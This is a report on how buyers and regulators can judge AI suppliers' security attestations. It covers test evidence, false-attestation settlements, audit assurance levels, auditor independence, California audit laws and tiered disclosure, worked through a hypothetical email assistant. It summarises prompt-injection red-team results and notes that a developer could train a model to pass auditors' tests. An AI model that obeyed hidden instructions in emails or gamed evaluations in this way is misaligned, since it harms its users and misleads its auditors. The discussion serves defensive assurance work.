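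How often developers disclose the sixth kind of evidence is unknown because the researchers did not look for it. None of the 30 indicators for the White House commitments, the 65 criteria for frameworks or the 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index* covers lists of open findings or penetration test reports. The Future of Life Institute says it concentrated on practices where it could identify meaningful differences between companies from the available evidence. That choice is practical, but it means that the indexes cover the most secretive areas least and that a developer who began publishing its open findings would gain few points, if any.

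Outsiders can catch a broken promise more easily if the promise was to publish something. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results normally appear. Anyone who looked for the card could see it was missing. If a developer promised that two people would approve every access to its model weights and then quietly dropped the rule, nobody outside the company would know.

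## Why does missing security evidence weaken an attestation?

Careless suppliers can sign a statement almost as easily as careful ones, but they will struggle much more to produce a good test record. A buyer who gets only the signature therefore learns little. If a careful supplier would normally send the record when asked, a buyer who asks and doesn't receive it should trust the supplier less.

### The argument in numbers

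Suppose a firm wants to estimate whether the email assistant's supplier really follows the practices in its attestation. Call a supplier that does so compliant. All the percentages here are illustrative. The firm starts at 50%, or even odds, and updates with Bayes' rule, the same rule that gave the value of a passed test, written here in odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of compliant suppliers who would do this ÷ share of non-compliant suppliers who would)

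Suppose 95% of compliant suppliers would sign the attestation, and so would 60% of non-compliant ones, because some lie and many more never checked. A signature then multiplies the odds that a supplier complies by about 1.6, which raises the firm's estimate of the probability of compliance from 50% to 61%. An independent test that 90% of compliant suppliers and 10% of non-compliant ones pass is much stronger evidence. A pass multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the estimate from 61% to 93%.

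Now suppose the supplier sends no test. Perhaps 20% of compliant suppliers would leave it out, for reasons such as cost or secrecy, compared with 70% of non-compliant ones. The firm's estimate then drops to 31%, which is lower than it was before the firm had a signature.

| What the firm sees | Compliant suppliers | Non-compliant suppliers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
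| A signature | 95% | 60% | 50% | 61% |
| A signature, then a passed test | 90% | 10% | 61% | 93% |
| A signature, then no test | 20% | 70% | 61% | 31% |

The 93% applies when every supplier must take the test. If suppliers can opt out at the rates in the last row, a supplier that volunteers ends up at 97% if it passes and 32% if it fails, and opting out is about as damaging as failing.

An easier test is worth less, as before. If half of non-compliant suppliers would pass, a pass would take the firm only to 74%.

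Leaving out the test counts against a supplier only because compliant suppliers are less likely than non-compliant ones to do it. If compliant suppliers also left it out 70% of the time, the firm's estimate would stay at 61%. So the 20% figure for compliant suppliers is the one worth disputing, and a supplier with a good excuse is in effect arguing that it should be higher.

### Three kinds of gap

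A firm that asks for a test record and doesn't get a usable one may be in any of three situations, each of which calls for a different response.

**No evidence exists.** This weakens an attestation most when the practice normally produces records. If the supplier says it reviews access every quarter but has no lists of accounts, the reviews probably didn't happen. An experienced engineer can do careful threat modelling without writing anything down, but the firm can't check that thinking, and it is lost when the engineer changes jobs. The supplier can still fix this kind of gap by doing the work now.

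**The supplier has the evidence but withholds it.** The result may be bad, or the details may be dangerous to disclose. What else the supplier withholds can help the firm judge which is more likely. The supplier has good reason to hide the six attacks that still work on version 3.3.1 of the email assistant, but hardly any reason to hide the date of the test, the version tested, the number of attempts or who ran it. If it refuses to give even these, it probably has a result it doesn't like.

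**The evidence covers another version or scope.** This gap is the easiest to miss because the firm has a document. In September, 2% of attacks on version 3.2 succeeded. If the supplier had offered that record as evidence for version 3.3 in November, the numbers would have been accurate for 3.2, but the rate for 3.3 turned out to be 18%. A supplier can make this mistake in good faith, so the firm should ask for a new record before judging the supplier's honesty.

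Test results are also hard to interpret without a threat model. The supplier's threat model lists five main attack paths, and the 300 attacks on version 3.3.1 covered only one of them, hidden instructions from strangers. A firm that saw only the 2% figure wouldn't know that the testers never tried to steal an administrator's password or to act as an employee and get the assistant to produce a scam email. It also couldn't tell whether four people with five days resemble the attackers it should worry about. A firm with the threat model but no test results is somewhat better off, because it at least knows which tests to ask for.

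### How buyers read silence

Economists have a stronger version of this argument, in which buyers barely need to ask for evidence. It goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five suppliers' products let through 2%, 10%, 18%, 26% and 34% of attacks in the same test. If none publishes its result, a buyer can only assume the average, 18%, for each. The suppliers at 2% and 10% publish because their results are better than that. The remaining three average 26%, so the supplier at 18% now has a reason to publish too. The last two average 30%, so the one at 26% also publishes. Only the worst supplier is still silent, and the buyer can infer from its silence that its result is worse than the others.

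The prediction holds only if publishing has no downside for the supplier, the supplier can't fake the result, and the buyer knows that a result exists. These conditions often fail in AI security, because some suppliers have never run a test and others would help attackers by publishing one. Buyers must also assume the worst of any supplier that says nothing.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that in an experiment. In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to give it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked the players what they believed, to see whether a player who acted oddly had misjudged the other side.

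Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback on how their choices had turned out.

A procurement officer may be warier than a participant in a game, but a firm that buys one email assistant gets very little feedback and may never find out that a stranger has its payroll file. If buyers assume that silent suppliers are average, the suppliers at 26% and 34% benefit from staying silent, because buyers treat them as if they were at 18%.

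A discussion of this research, published on the economics site VoxEU, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what missing disclosures mean. Buyers can also use a simple form with a line for each record they expect, because "Independent test: not supplied" is harder to overlook than a page that never mentions a test.

### Can penalties make up for missing evidence?

A signature would be stronger evidence of compliance if suppliers risked serious punishment for signing falsely. If the threat of punishment cut the share of non-compliant suppliers who sign from 60% to 20%, a signature alone would raise the firm's confidence that a supplier complies from 50% to 83%. US defence contracting is a good place to look for this effect, because contractors vouch for their own security and can face large claims if they lie.

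*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that contractors with certain sensitive information have had to follow NIST security standards since 2017. For eight years the government largely relied on them to report their own compliance. The Pentagon's scoring method assigns low confidence to scores that contractors generate themselves, according to the consultancy ITG.

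Later checks found serious problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, selected 26 contractors for an audit. In 2019 it found that companies didn't consistently implement the required controls, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In 2022 the watchdog reviewed 10 research contractors, and all 10 were in violation, according to CSIS. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) recommended that officials verify measures as basic as multi-factor authentication. The samples were small and the 26 contractors were not randomly selected, so these official findings can't give a failure rate for the whole industry. They also don't measure how accurate contractors' own scores were.

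LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110, but the National Law Review reports that government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024. The lowest possible score is −203, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, roughly three-quarters of the value of the contracts, which 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* puts at about $680,000. This is a single case that prosecutors chose to pursue, so it doesn't show how accurate a typical score is.

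#### What the settlements establish

LOGZONE settled under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false claims. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. After a settlement, the government's account of a company's conduct remains an allegation unless the company admits it. Assessors gave LOGZONE the score of −170, but no court has ruled that the company lied.

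The Georgia Tech case involved two of the three gaps. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* (2025) describes allegations that a lab doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus tools until December 2021. In December 2020 the university reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" environment, which would put the evidence entirely out of scope. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes the $875,000 payment as far less than observers had expected.

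Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina sold agencies machines with vulnerable software for more than seven years and falsely claimed that the software met ISO and NIST standards. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that the company denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

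MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025 in a case about security evidence that existed but was not disclosed. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. MORSECORP admitted the core facts in its settlement agreement, whereas the claims against Georgia Tech and Illumina remain allegations.

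These sums could frighten a small supplier, but the chance of having to pay them may be low. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that it had supported five investigations of suspected false attestations since 2022, in an industry of about 200,000 companies by GAO's estimate. Other agencies may have run more. Punishment is also slow. Georgia Tech settled nearly five years after it submitted its score. MITRE (2024) told the Pentagon that contract terms combined with self-assessment were "not an effective deterrent", citing the number of intrusions since 2017.

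Insiders started the Georgia Tech, Illumina and MORSECORP cases, and a government audit started LOGZONE's. So the penalties depended on someone who had access to more than the signed attestation. A private firm that buys the email assistant has even less protection, because the False Claims Act covers only public money.

#### The SolarWinds case

A statement on a company's own website can also lead to a lawsuit, although the best-known case ended unresolved. The software company SolarWinds had published a Security Statement describing its access controls, password rules and secure development methods. Hackers breached its flagship Orion software in 2020 (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). In October 2023 the SEC, the US securities regulator, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown.

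The SEC alleged that the company's staff knew the Security Statement was wrong. The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement* describes one piece of the SEC's evidence, a 2019 internal check that found only 2 of 43 access controls in place.

In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case but let the claims about the Security Statement continue. Paul Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* quotes the ruling that the statements on access and passwords, "as pled, were materially misleading by a wide margin". The judge wrote "as pled" because a court at that stage assumes that the allegations are true, so this was not a finding that SolarWinds had misled anyone.

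The SEC dropped the rest of the case on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring it again. It gave no view on whether the statement was accurate. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision was at the agency's discretion and doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The case therefore doesn't prove that false security statements get punished or that SolarWinds told the truth.

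American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that the case also made industry leaders worry that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses in case someone later used the documents against them. That worry is reasonable, because the SEC would have had less to quote if SolarWinds had never checked its 43 controls. Buyers can encourage honest record-keeping by treating a dated list of problems and fixes as a better sign than no list.

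### Confidentiality, cost and paperwork

Suppliers can have honest reasons for leaving out evidence. Such a reason helps the attestation more if it also shows that the evidence wasn't worth having than if it only explains why the evidence is missing.

Suppliers can have a good reason to withhold their tests, since publishing them might help attackers. Suppose this risk led half of compliant suppliers to withhold them, instead of 20%. The firm's estimate would then fall from 61% to 53%, not to 31%. But even the best reason for withholding tests can only return the estimate to 61%, its level after the supplier signed the attestation. It can't raise the estimate to 93%, because it doesn't show that the test results were good. A supplier can address the confidentiality problem by letting an outsider read the record in private, and one that refuses has to explain why secrecy rules that out too.

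Cost has a similar effect, especially on small suppliers. The Pentagon had planned to require outside assessments of many contractors from 10 November 2026 under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced on 13 July that it was suspending this requirement because of "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". Contractors still assess themselves, and the government checks some of them.

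CSIS reports that the Pentagon estimated a first assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. Most of the rest is for preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration puts the total at up to about $594,000, but much of the difference probably pays for security that contractors have been required to have since 2017. CSIS warns that some critics confuse the cost of being assessed with the cost of that security. A company that needs another few hundred thousand dollars to comply doesn't yet meet the security requirements, so its expense is more than the cost of proving compliance.

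Some good companies would have struggled to get an assessment at any price. By late 2025 the programme had only 633 certified assessors, and small businesses make up about three-quarters of the industry. If cost and queues led 60% of compliant small suppliers to go without a test, a missing test would lower the firm's estimate only from 61% to 58%. A buyer who holds a small supplier to the standard of a large one will therefore reject some good products. That is a strong argument for subsidies, cheaper tests or lower requirements for low-risk uses, but it gives the buyer no extra reason to believe an untested product is safe.

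Contractors themselves seem less sure of their unaudited scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026, before the suspension. Their average self-score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very or extremely confident in their score had fallen from 89% to 65%. The survey's sponsor, CyberSheath, sells compliance services and gains from such doubts. The drop in confidence may also be a good sign, if contractors had begun to check their scores more carefully as outside assessments approached.

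For the email assistant, the testing cost per customer depends mostly on the number of customers. Four testers spent five days on each of two versions, or 320 hours. At $100 an hour that is $32,000, or $64 per customer with 500 customers and $6,400 with five. A supplier with five customers could reasonably ask them to share the bill, or sell the assistant without letting it send anything until the supplier can afford the test.

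The paperwork objection is more serious because it can show that the missing evidence wasn't worth having. If careless suppliers can produce a document about as easily as careful ones, the buyer loses little by not seeing it. Suppose 95% of compliant suppliers and 85% of the others could produce a written security policy. Receiving one would raise the probability that the supplier is compliant from 61% to only 64%. While the engineers were writing it, they weren't fixing the six open findings. Vought made a similar complaint when OMB stopped requiring the software attestation form.

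Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked industry which controls meaningfully reduce risk and which create administrative overhead. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to focus less on assessments of a single moment.

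So the objection holds for documents that people write mainly for the buyer, but not for records that the work produces anyway. Running 300 attacks produces a log, which the engineers need to know what to fix. Even a document that is easy to produce can matter when it is missing. With the percentages above, the chance that a supplier is compliant would fall to 35% if it couldn't produce a written policy, because almost every compliant supplier has one.

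## Who should check the evidence, and how much should be published?

A furniture shop that buys the email assistant probably can't judge the log of the 300 attacks, and the supplier won't want to share it while six of the attacks still work. An outsider can ease both problems by reading the log and telling customers what is in it. Customers then need to know how thoroughly the outsider checked, and who chose and paid them.

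### How deep the check goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | This system has no glaring problems that standard tests would find |
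| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any decision or system; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no large undisclosed training runs |
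| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Well-studied cryptography holds, and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company keeps to agreed limits even if it is trying to evade them |

Suppose an auditor examined the company that developed the email assistant's model. At AAL-1, the auditor could spend three weeks attacking the model with hidden instructions but would have to accept the developer's account of who can access the weights. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the developer's injection tests and read the records of the decision to release the model. The auditor would then use statistical signatures to check that customers get the model the auditor examined, which the supplier can't check reliably from outside.

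In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies followed this advice.

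Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. An AAL-2 audit could therefore cost a developer about as much as California's largest fine for one violation. The email assistant's supplier could hardly afford even AAL-1, which would cost at least $600 for each of its 500 customers. The supplier can still state what its testers assumed without checking, for example that the copy they attacked had the same settings as the customers' version.

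Accountants use a similar scale with two levels. For limited assurance, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd figures, then reports having found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers more direct evidence and states that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee.

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance, even in its wording. In the paper's sample conclusion, the auditors "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample for AAL-2 is a positive statement that the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This is closer to reasonable assurance, although an AAL-2 audit would still miss sophisticated fraud. AAL-4 has no equivalent in accounting, and the idea for it comes from the verification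 of arms control treaties. "Independently audited" could describe any of the four levels, so a buyer should ask which level an audit reached. This applies equally to the audits due under Illinois law and the White House accord.

Even a deep audit can mislead if it examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that cover a developer's best-behaved product but miss an internal tool with wider permissions, or that find the public interface well protected but miss that the servers holding the weights are exposed. The email assistant's supplier could pass a thorough audit of version 3.3.1 and still keep copies of customers' emails on an unprotected test machine.

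### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative in a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had different technicians repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

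Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate reports.

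The trial shows that auditors who had been reporting falsely could report much more accurately when their incentives changed. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonuses.

The incentive problem probably applies to AI too. Illinois and California both prohibit fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still choose its auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

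Gujarat's remedy is harder to apply to AI systems. A technician can measure the same chimney twice and compare both readings with a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for prompt injection, and two honest red teams could get very different results for the same product. Assigning auditors at random also works best when there are many interchangeable auditors, but few people can competently assess both a model's internals and its possible use in making biological weapons. Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on the reports, whereas a private buyer can only refuse to buy.

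Repeat checks are the easiest part to adopt. Suppose the email assistant's testers had wanted to please the supplier and recorded only 6 of the 54 successful attacks. A second team that reran 30 of the 294 recorded failures, chosen at random, would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 48 hidden successes. Even if a successful attack worked only half the time when repeated, that chance would be only about 7%. Rerunning a tenth of the attacks should take at most a tenth of the original testers' time, or 16 hours.

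A buyers' association could also collect each customer's $64 share of the testing cost, choose a testing company at random from an approved list, and set aside a small amount for the second team. The supplier would no longer choose its testers, but the total cost would hardly change.

### Who approves the auditors

A buyers' association would need a source for its approved list. California will register AI auditors and give some of them a further official designation. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to set this up.

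California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the conditions. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations and include a signed and dated compliance statement. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could check a signed statement against its evidence years later.

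SB 813 adds a voluntary designation for "independent verification organisations". The state will consider their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and will set procedures for suspending or removing them. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge market rates to the companies they assess. No company has to hire one, but in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

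Neither scheme is operating yet. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed them up, and the criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the register, May and December 2027. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, officials and outside experts also had until 16 November to advise on placing independent monitors inside AI labs.

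A covered audit examines controls a company needs to comply with state law. The furniture shop wants to know whether a stranger could use an email to extract its files. The scheme would not cover that question unless a state law required the controls that prevent this. A registered auditor could still answer it, but the registration rules might not apply to that work.

AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and testified for the California bills, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that auditors stake their reputations on their work. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The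 example also works against the argument, because fear for its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving the books.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 as premature because California hasn't decided which uses of AI need outside checks. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require auditors to have minimum experience, a record of similar work or independent validation of their methods. This is its best objection, because customers and courts may trust a state-designated auditor more than it deserves. The group also feared that mentioning audits in court would make them compulsory in practice. It would prefer impact assessments and risk management programmes, but companies would carry these out themselves, leaving buyers with more self-attestation. OpenAI belongs to the group but supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI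 auditing laws* (2026).

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature passed HB 797, which required a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

#### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verifiers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December.

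The non-profit Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes this model of verification, likes that the bill doesn't fix one testing method in law. The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Competition could lead verifiers to improve their methods, but companies may also shop around for the most lenient one, as Gujarat's plants could. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anything exposed it. Random repeat checks would expose it sooner. The wider package also drew opposition because it would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would make the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois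 federal.

#### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

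According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in late September. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order that would have provided it didn't win enough support within the administration.

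The developers know more about testing frontier models than most officials do, and could probably agree on standards faster than Congress. But they would control the body that certifies their auditors. Bill Gates, among other critics that month, said self-regulation was not enough for AI. The planned body is modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms but answers to the SEC. Without a similar overseer, nobody outside the industry could overrule the new body if it certified a lenient auditor.

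Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. Like the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This seems better than relying on developers alone, because it would use outside expertise and still give the public some control. But it would take time to set up, and until then buyers will have to check an auditor's independence themselves.

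### The risks of letting outsiders in

Auditors can also leak what they see. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. The Google-supported study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on discussions with 39 experts.

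The study rates how much each kind of access would increase different risks. The table gives the highest-rated risks for each.

| What an outsider can reach | Highest-rated risks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to queries | Jailbreaks | High |
| The model's internals, read only | Theft of the weights; accidental exposure | High |
| The model's internals, with permission to change them | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the work ends | High |
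| Settings and standing instructions | Jailbreaks and prompt injection; leaks; stolen credentials; continuing access | Medium |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure | High |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | High |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Continuing access | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; continuing access | High |

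These ratings are the experts' judgements, not measured rates, and some of the attacks are still theoretical. The ratings also concern closed frontier models, whereas the email assistant's supplier has no weights for an auditor to steal. It does have settings, test results and connections to customers' mail.

Access to test results is among the least risky kinds overall, but leaked results can still help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues warn that someone who obtains a threat model can use it to choose targets. They put threat models in the deepest of their three levels of access, alongside full training data, and evaluation results in the middle level. Suppliers could likewise share test results more widely than the threat model behind them.

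Most of the recommended controls are ordinary security practices. Evaluators should use two-factor authentication and credentials that expire automatically, and developers should log each session and require evaluators by contract to destroy the data afterwards. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts. The company shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could train its next model to pass them.

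### Three tiers of disclosure

A supplier can also reduce the risk by giving different readers different versions of the evidence. The public gets a summary, buyers and regulators get a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement, and a reviewer reads everything else on site without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose redacted audit reports for outsiders and full ones for boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

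Redaction can easily go too far. A threat model that reads "Attack path 1: [removed]. Control: [removed]. Residual risk: low" would be safe to publish, but the firm would learn no more from it than from the original four-line attestation. Too little redaction could be worse, because it would reveal the six working attacks.

The middle tier is the hardest to get right. A criminal could become a customer by buying one subscription, so nothing in that tier should cause serious harm if it leaks. It should still include whatever a customer could act on. If the firm knows that all six successful attacks used calendar replies, it can switch calendar replies off until the supplier fixes them. It has little use for the exact wording of the attacks.

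The supplier could divide the five rows of its threat model, updated after the November test, like this:

| Row of the threat model | Public summary | Buyers and regulators | On-site review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger hides an instruction in an email | The attack path; 6 of 300 attacks succeeded on version 3.3.1; all six are still open | All six used calendar replies; how to switch these off; date for the fix | Text of the attacks; filter rules |
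| An employee gets the assistant to draft a scam | The attack path; the November test didn't cover it | What the logs record about employees; date and result of the last test, if any | Wordings that got past the filter |
| A criminal steals an administrator's password | The attack path; changes of permission need two people | Number of administrators; how the supplier tells customers about a change | Administrators' names; access logs; the approval system's settings |
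| Someone tampers with or replaces the rented model | The attack path; the supplier checks the model daily | The model's dated name; the developer's duty to give notice; result of the last alarm test | The daily test questions, which someone could train a replacement model to pass |
| The assistant uses access nobody meant it to have | The attack path; the network blocks unapproved connections | List of approved connections, so the firm can check its own | The monitor's rules; details of the fake password used in tests |

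All five attack paths appear in the public summary because attackers can already find them in OWASP's free lists. Leaving out four of them would mostly mislead buyers, who might assume that the 300 attacks tested everything. The three assumptions can be public too. The firm particularly needs to see the assumption that it has set its own file permissions correctly, since nobody else can check that.

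Nasr and colleagues found that keeping defences secret helps less than suppliers might hope. Suppliers should therefore publicly describe their controls in general terms and keep their strictest secrecy for working attacks, passwords and test questions.

A buyer who sees only the summary also needs to know that it matches the full record. The on-site reviewer can read both and sign a statement that the summary is fair, naming the version and date. The supplier can publish a hash of the full threat model so that a later reviewer can confirm it is the same document. The supplier should also list what it removed and why. SB 813 requires verification organisations that redact their annual reports to do the same, as far as is safe, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

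One reviewer can do this for all 500 customers, which is cheaper and safer than letting 500 firms read the attacks. If the supplier refuses without good reason to let any outsider see the full record, Brundage and colleagues would have an auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds documents. The firm could then treat the affected rows as untested, and keep the system's ability to send messages switched off if the missing record is the one covering emails from strangers.
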